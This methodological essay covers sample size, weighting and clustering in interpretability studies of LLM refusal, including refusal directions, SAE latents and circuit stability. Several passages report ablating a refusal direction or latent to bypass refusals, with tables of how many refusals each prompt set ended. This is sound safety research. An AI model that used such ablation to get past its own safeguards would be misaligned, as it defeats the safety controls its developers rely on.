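Unlike pooled benchmarks, chat logs can be used to estimate how often people make each kind of request. But it is difficult to find enough harmful requests in them. If 1 percent of logged prompts are harmful and each conversation contributes one prompt, collecting 128 harmful prompts, as many as Arditi and colleagues used to extract a refusal direction, takes about 128 / 0.01 = 12,800 conversations. If the study needs prompts that the model refuses, and it refuses only half of the harmful ones, that rises to about 25,600.

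Rare categories require far more conversations. Suppose one category makes up 80 percent of the harmful prompts that users send, and ten others share the remaining 20 percent equally. Each of the ten accounts for 2 percent of harmful prompts, or one logged prompt in 5,000. Finding 32 prompts in one of these categories requires about 160,000 conversations.

The same imbalance affects how researchers summarise a result. Suppose a mechanism explains 95 percent of refusals in the common category and 40 percent in each of the ten rarer ones. Weighting by traffic gives

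0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 40 = 84 percent,

while giving each category equal weight gives

(95 + 10 × 40) / 11 = 45 percent.

If the model refuses at the same rate in every category, the traffic-weighted figure is the share of all refusals in actual use that the mechanism explains. The unweighted figure is the average share it explains per category, regardless of traffic. A company that wants to predict how changing the mechanism would affect its service needs the traffic-weighted figure. The unweighted figure is more relevant to the claim that refusal in general works this way, because the traffic-weighted figure can be high even when the mechanism fails to explain refusals in most categories.

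Neither calculation accounts for severity. A rare category may contain the requests that would do the most damage, so a safety team might reasonably give it more weight than either does. Publishing the results for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

### What real prompts cost

The first difficulty with chat logs is labelling the prompts. Suppose 128 of 12,800 logged prompts are harmful, and an automatic filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 115 harmful prompts and 634 harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged prompts would be harmful, so people would have to check all 749. The 13 harmful prompts that the filter missed would probably be subtler than the rest, and a study that used only flagged prompts would under-represent them.

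In a conversation with several turns, a final message such as "continue" may be harmless by itself, but the model's activations on it also depend on the earlier turns. Researchers can keep only opening messages, which are easier to label and compare, but this excludes attacks that build up gradually. If they keep whole conversations, they should compare harmful and harmless ones with similar numbers of turns.

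Differences in language can confound a comparison just as differences in topic can. Matching the languages removes the problem. Translating everything into English also removes it, but discards the evidence about how the model treats requests in other languages.

Privacy limits which chat logs researchers can get and what those logs contain. People put names, addresses and medical details into chats, so a company may be unable to share its logs at all. LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces many personal names with placeholders, which a model may process differently from names. Researchers can rewrite private prompts, but then they are studying synthetic text again.

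Developers are less likely to have trained a model on real prompts that are recent and unpublished than on public benchmark prompts. Published chat logs lose this advantage as developers begin to train on them. A model trained on benchmark prompts, with or without model refusals, may refuse them because it has learned them individually. WildJailbreak is a particular risk because it was made for safety training. To check for this problem, a researcher can compare a benchmark's original prompts with new requests of the same kind and severity. A large difference in refusal rates or activations may mean that the model has learned the originals, although wording could also cause it.

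### The text an SAE learns from

A study that uses SAE latents depends on the SAE's training text as well as on its own prompts. For *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. One used text from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other used text from the Pile, a large collection made up mostly of web text, books and code. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

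The team computed a refusal direction from the model's activations on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then passed those activations through each SAE and recomputed the direction from the reconstructions. The chat-trained SAE gave a direction much closer to the original than the web-trained SAE did, and one of its latents approximated the original better than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE.

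General measures of quality barely reflected this. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE explained 81 percent of the variance in activations and the web-trained one 75 percent. A researcher could reasonably have accepted the web-trained SAE on that basis and concluded that the model had no clear refusal latent.

Ablating the chat-trained latent bypassed refusal on 100 JailbreakBench instructions slightly more often than ablating the refusal direction. The closest latent in the web-trained SAE was less effective and seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. The team suggests that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE with a limited number of latents to learn one for them.

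For reconstructing the refusal direction, an SAE's training text mattered more than whether its activations came from the base model or the chat model. An SAE trained on chat text and base model activations did better than one trained on web text and chat model activations. An SAE trained on user instructions without the replies also beat the web-trained SAE, with only a quarter of the tokens.

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on each combination of model and text, and the model was very small, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to larger models or wider SAEs. The result may still explain the odd latents that Prakash and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, most of which had labels about programming constructs and punctuation. If the SAE in that study was trained mainly on web text, it may have lacked a latent for refusal and spread the direction over many unrelated ones. Repeating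 the search on the same prompts with an SAE trained on chat text would test this.

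## How many prompts a claim needs

Joad and colleagues checked whether 32 prompts of each kind were enough for their eleven refusal directions. They recomputed the directions on Gemma with up to 128 prompts that call for refusal and steered the model again. Refusal rates, over-refusal rates and accuracies stayed within 0.04 of their earlier values.

The check had little chance of finding a problem. Only four of the eleven categories had 128 prompts, and the original directions for those four already made Gemma refuse at least 98 percent of the test prompts. The largest change, a drop of 0.04 in the refusal rate, came from the direction for incomplete requests, for which the team had only 55 prompts. Repeating the comparison at a lower steering strength would be more informative.

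### The same number of prompts, very different results

The effect of ablation depended much more on the choice of prompts. In another appendix, Joad and colleagues looked for one direction whose removal would end refusals of every kind. They tried several ways of choosing a few dozen prompts, ablated the direction each one produced, and counted how many prompts the model stopped refusing in a pool that covers all eleven categories.

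The team sampled its "curated" set from WildGuardMix alone, taking 32 prompts of each kind and filtering them by the collection's own label for whether a reply was a refusal. The description mentions no selection by hand, despite the set's name. A round-robin set takes three or five prompts from each of the eleven categories, for a total of 33 or 55. A "Crisp" set also draws on the separate categories, but keeps only short questions that the tested model refuses crisply. The team drew the round-robin and Crisp sets with five random seeds each and reused the curated set's harmless prompts in both.

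| Refusals ended (%) | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Curated, one set of 32** | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| **Round-robin 33, mean of five seeds** | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| **Round-robin 55, mean of five seeds** | 27.0 | 29.6 | 43.3 |
| **Crisp, mean of five seeds** | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| **Crisp, best seed** | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| **"Round-robin" row in the paper's main table** | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

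On Qwen-7B, the five round-robin sets of 33 prompts eliminated between 16.8 and 63.8 percent of refusals, although each had the same number of prompts from each category. A range of 47 points over five draws suggests a standard deviation of about 20 points, and so a standard error of about 9 points for the mean of the five. A study that drew only one such set could have reported almost any result in that range.

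Larger sets didn't help. The mean was lower with 55 prompts than with 33 on all three models and on the smaller Qwen-1.8B. Five seeds are too few to show that extra prompts make the results worse, but the choice of prompts evidently mattered more than the number.

The last row of the table has a serious reporting problem. The main text describes it as a round-robin direction sampled across all eleven categories, but its Qwen figure matches the curated set, which has only one source, and its Llama and Gemma figures match the best Crisp seeds. The five-seed means for the round-robin recipe are roughly half the figures in that row. Picking the best Crisp seed adds only two to four points, so most of the gap comes from switching recipes. The Llama figures are also weaker evidence because, according to their caption, the 256 test prompts are ones that Qwen-1.8B refused, and Llama may have answered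 some of them without ablation.

Joad and colleagues use this row as evidence that different kinds of refusal share a large common component. That conclusion partly holds, because on Qwen-7B a single direction from one source ended most refusals in the pool. But the row doesn't support the idea that mixing sources makes a direction general.

The curated set may also have done well by chance. It is one fixed set, so nobody knows how much the result would vary across sets chosen the same way. Drawing several more sets from WildGuardMix with the same filter would show this with little effort.

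### How noise falls as prompts are added

A short calculation shows how closely two directions computed from separate random samples should agree. Let μ be the true difference between the harmful and harmless means, and let v₁ and v₀ be the variances of the activations in the two groups, summed over all dimensions. An estimate from n prompts per group equals μ plus noise whose average squared length is (v₁ + v₀)/n.

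If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the noise in one estimate is nearly at right angles both to μ and to the noise in the other. The dot product of the two estimates is then about |μ|², and each has a squared length of about |μ|² + (v₁ + v₀)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + c/n), where c = (v₁ + v₀) / |μ|².

The constant c measures noise relative to signal. When n equals c, noise and signal have the same length and the expected cosine is 0.5.

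After the earlier correction for shared prompts, directions from one of Joad's categories agree at about 0.95 with 32 prompts per group. That implies c = 32 × (1/0.95 − 1), or about 1.7, which gives these values for other sample sizes:

| Prompts per group | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| **8** | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| **32** | 0.95 | 0.97 |
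| **128** | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each value in the last column is the square root of the one beside it, a relationship that can be checked against real data. Joad and colleagues report that separate samples of 32 and 32 from a large mixed pool agree with each other at 0.92. The formula predicts that such samples will agree with the direction from the whole pool at √0.92, or 0.96, which is the figure in their text. However, one of their tables gives 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the prediction matches only if the text is right.

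A few dozen prompts are therefore enough to estimate a direction when the two groups differ strongly, but the constant c grows when they differ less. In the earlier example of matched pairs, matching cut the length of the difference from 3 to 1. If the noise stays the same, c becomes nine times as large, and a cosine of 0.95 needs 288 pairs instead of 32. If the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.8, the noise variance falls to a fifth and about 58 pairs are enough. If 32 matched pairs give a useless direction, the study may just have used too few pairs.

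The direction between refused and answered harmless prompts is noisier too, with repeated estimates agreeing at 0.77. If those estimates also used 32 prompts per group, c is about 9.6, and reaching 0.95 would take roughly 180 over-refusals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tracked how steering vectors approach a reference vector computed from 500 pairs and found that the speed differs between datasets. Researchers should therefore estimate c on their own prompts rather than borrow it from another study.

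The formula covers only sampling noise. Joad and colleagues also compared directions from their large pool with one computed from 161 refused harmful prompts and 194 answered harmless ones in XSTest. If XSTest is about as noisy as the pool, sampling noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.95, but the average was 0.70. The rest of the drop below 1 presumably comes from the difference in source.

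Two directions can have a high cosine similarity and still give very different results when ablated, as Joad's two WildGuardMix directions did. A study that makes a claim about ablation should therefore resample the prompts and repeat the ablation, rather than rely on cosines alone.

### Claims about every prompt of a kind

Some claims leave no room for exceptions, such as the claim that a model refuses every request about weapons through the same latent. Suppose a researcher tests n randomly chosen prompts and finds no exception. If exceptions made up a share p of the population, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on p:

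p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

If a claim holds on one randomly chosen prompt, the 95 percent confidence upper bound on its exception rate is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. If it holds on all of 32 prompts, the bound is about 9 percent, and with 100 prompts it is about 3 percent. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 prompts without an exception. One exception among 32 prompts raises the bound from 9 to 14 percent.

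A hand-picked prompt doesn't provide even the 95 percent bound, because the calculation assumes that exceptions are as likely to be sampled as other prompts. If refusals with a different mechanism never produced readable graphs, Anthropic's team could publish a thousand cases without finding an exception, however common exceptions were. When prompts are filtered by outcome, the bound applies only to prompts that pass the filter.

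Near-duplicates also invalidate the calculation. In Kwon's experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 120 AdvBench prompts that contained an alarming word. If those prompts were independent draws, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions would be 2.5 percent, but AdvBench is repetitive, so the true bound is higher.

### Prompts that come in clusters

Two prompts about the same kind of harm tend to give similar results, so the second adds less information than a prompt about something new. Suppose every category contains m prompts, and results for two prompts in the same category have correlation r. The variance of the overall average is then

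1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be with the same number of independent prompts.

Joad's version of SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 categories. If r is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 440 prompts carry as much information as about 119 independent ones. Adding more prompts to the same categories could never raise that number above 44/0.3, or about 147. Spreading the original 440 over 88 categories of five would raise it to 200.

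The value of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. The correlation r equals the share of the total variance that lies between categories, so a researcher can estimate it from results by category. Joad's results for ablating a safety direction, with 47 prompts in each of eleven categories, give an r of about 0.23 for Gemma and about 0.15 for Llama and Qwen. These estimates are rough because there are only eleven categories. With an r of 0.23, the 517 Gemma prompts provide about as much information about refusal in general as 45 independent prompts would.

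Psychologists have faced this problem too. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised experiments that tested people on a list of words and then drew conclusions about language. The usual statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the words as fixed, so a few unusual words could produce a significant result. Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a later explanation of the debate. It also notes that treating items as fixed isn't an error when a study makes claims only about the items it tested.

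Researchers have also had trouble applying the lesson. Clark warned that running separate analyses by people and by items doesn't solve the problem. About 25 years later, Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, were still correcting what they called common misconceptions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies similar reasoning to tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When questions come in related groups, the standard error needs an extra term:

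SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. The formula works for groups of unequal size and doesn't require guessing r.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring 1.88 gives a variance factor of 3.5, which corresponds to an r of 0.28 with groups of ten. This is a useful comparison for the assumed 0.3, although ten translations of one problem may seem more alike than ten requests about fraud.

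Conversations in chat logs are also clustered by user. *RAW* (2026) studied whether people continue a conversation after a model refuses. For one group of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, from a pool with more than 10,000 users, accounting for repeated conversations by the same users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, a 43-fold increase in variance. Researchers who take prompts from chat logs can avoid most of this problem by using one conversation per user.

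Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 60 items with several replies each and found that its precision depended on the number of items, because most of the variance came from real differences between them. A few repeats still help in labelling outcomes. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority outcome over 20 replies for 92.5 percent of prompts, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95 percent. Researchers can use libraries such as *evalci* (2026) to compute clustered and paired standard errors for model evaluations.

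### Circuits change more than directions

A circuit usually needs more prompts than a direction. The researcher has to decide whether each of thousands of connections belongs to the circuit, and those near the cutoff enter or leave as the prompts change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) measured the stability of both circuits and steering vectors on Gemma-2-2B by drawing contrasting prompts twice from the same pools. It compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index was 0.77 for circuits related to toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. Steering vectors built from the same circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging over many features hides most of the changes in individual connections.

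Méloux and colleagues measured the 56 percent overlap across 100 bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by drawing from the original prompts with replacement. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap index of 0.56 means that each shares about 72 percent of its connections with the other. Overlap was higher when the team generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). The team concludes that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual connections.

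That conclusion needs some caution. For a simple average, a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size, so it is odd that resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. The datasets may have differed in size or otherwise. The paraphrase figure also leaves out one of the three tasks.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A fixed threshold is hard to apply because the index depends on circuit size. Some of their circuits have only seven connections, so replacing one lowers the index from 1 to 0.75. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of all connections, their expected index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 when p is 5 percent and 0.33 when p is 50 percent.

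A study should therefore report what random circuits of the same size would score. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of connections and found that circuits from variants of the same task had average indices between 0.30 and 0.66, far above chance. They also compared each failure to transfer with the variation from resampling. One circuit on Qwen2.5-7B fell 54 points short on another variant, and resampling explained only about 5 points. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied both the sampled prompts and the analysis settings. On a scale where 0 means identical circuits, its circuits scored 0.27 and random ones of the same size scored 0.42. The circuits contained real information, but much less than a single published diagram suggests.

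Other work from 2026 is more encouraging. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds for twelve model-task combinations. It selects whole components instead of connections, which leaves fewer borderline decisions. Two other papers studied vision models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that stability rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only circuits that withstand a limited number of changes to the dataset, and its repeated runs overlapped at 0.97.

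*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) provides the best evidence on refusal. It used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a bomb or a model from everyday items, to identify attention heads that react to the harmful word, and heads and neurons that push the reply towards refusal. Scaling up the weights of these components raised the average share of safe replies under an automated attack from 43.2 to 69.7 percent across six models.

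To test stability, Chu and colleagues repeated the selection on five random subsets, each with 80 percent of the pairs (about 41). The index was 0.79 to 0.97 for the refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for the neurons. These figures are too optimistic as a guide to new prompts, because any two subsets share about 33 pairs. Average scores from two entirely new sets of 51 pairs would differ about twice as much as scores from two such subsets. Splitting the pairs into halves would be a fairer test, though each half would be small.

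*NeST* (2026) used classifiers to identify neurons related to safety. The neurons selected with different classifier training seeds had an average overlap index of 0.77. When the researchers changed the harmful dataset, the index exceeded 0.90 for most models. They conclude that the neurons aren't specific to one dataset. But every run used the same harmless prompts as the other half of the contrast, which could explain part of the agreement.

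### A worked plan

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that ablating one direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stops at least 70 percent of its refusals of harmful requests. The target population is single, human-written English requests of up to 100 tokens that the model refuses. Each category of harm gets equal weight because the claim is more about refusal across different harms than refusal in typical traffic. Jailbreaks, long conversations and other languages are outside the population, so the claim must exclude them.

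A researcher can use SORRY-Bench's 44 categories as strata, which are groups sampled separately. The researcher randomly selects 14 categories for finding the direction and holds out the other 30 for testing it. Success on the held-out categories shows that the direction works on kinds of harm that were not used to find it.

Each of the 14 categories supplies 12 refused prompts for computing the direction and another 4 for choosing the layer and token position. Every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same subject and in the same form. If r is 0.3, the 14 × 12 = 168 harmful prompts are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. Joad's mixed pool implies a c of about 2.8, so repeated estimates of the direction should have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Matching the harmful and harmless prompts may make c larger, which the researcher should check with a pilot study on a few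 categories. If the expected cosine is too low, adding categories will help much more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

The number of test prompts follows from the precision the claim needs. If ablation ends 80 percent of refusals and r is again 0.3, the 30 held-out categories give these margins:

| Prompts per category | Total | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
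| **5** | 150 | 68 | ±9.5 points |
| **10** | 300 | 81 | ±8.7 points |
| **20** | 600 | 90 | ±8.3 points |
| **Unlimited** | – | 100 | ±7.8 points |

Ten prompts per category is a sensible choice. Five would give nearly the same margin overall, but the results for each category would be very rough. A margin of ±5 points isn't achievable here because it would take at least 74 categories.

The model won't refuse every candidate prompt. In the LessWrong replication of the refusal-direction study, it refused 54 percent of 550 harmful prompts. At that rate, the researcher needs about 30 candidates in each of the 14 categories and 19 in each of the 30 categories, or 990 in total. SORRY-Bench, as Joad's team used it, supplies ten per category, so people have to write the rest. Including both SORRY-Bench prompts and newly written ones in the test also lets the researcher compare the two sources.

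The researcher generates three replies to each prompt and keeps the prompt if the model refuses in at least two. Some of the kept prompts will be borderline, and the model may answer them on another attempt without any intervention. A second run without ablation measures how often that happens, and ablating random directions shows how much any disturbance of the activations would affect refusal.

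For the confidence interval, the researcher draws 30 categories with replacement from the 30 held-out ones, takes all the prompts in each, and averages the category success rates. Repeating this 10,000 times and discarding the top and bottom 2.5 percent of the averages gives a 95 percent interval. The results for each prompt with and without ablation should stay paired when resampling. *Compared to What?* (2026) pairs prompts with their altered versions this way in its bootstrap. An average of 80 percent with an interval of roughly 71 to 89 would support the claim.

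Resampling prompts within fixed categories would give a much narrower margin of about ±3.8 points. That margin is correct for claims about only these 30 categories. Applying it to harmful requests in general would repeat the error Clark described, with categories in place of words.

This interval is calculated for a fixed direction, so it doesn't include the kind of variation that Joad's team saw between seeds. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole procedure with five random divisions of the 44 categories and report all five results. The same prompts can be used each time if every category has enough of them for either role.

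For each category, the report should give the refusal rate, the number of prompts kept, and the success rate. It should also include r, the results for old and new prompts, both control runs, and any loss of ability on harmless requests. Listing the categories where ablation failed is especially useful. Even if ablation ended most refusals in each of the 30 categories, it could still fail in up to 9.5 percent of similar ones, according to the upper bound given earlier.
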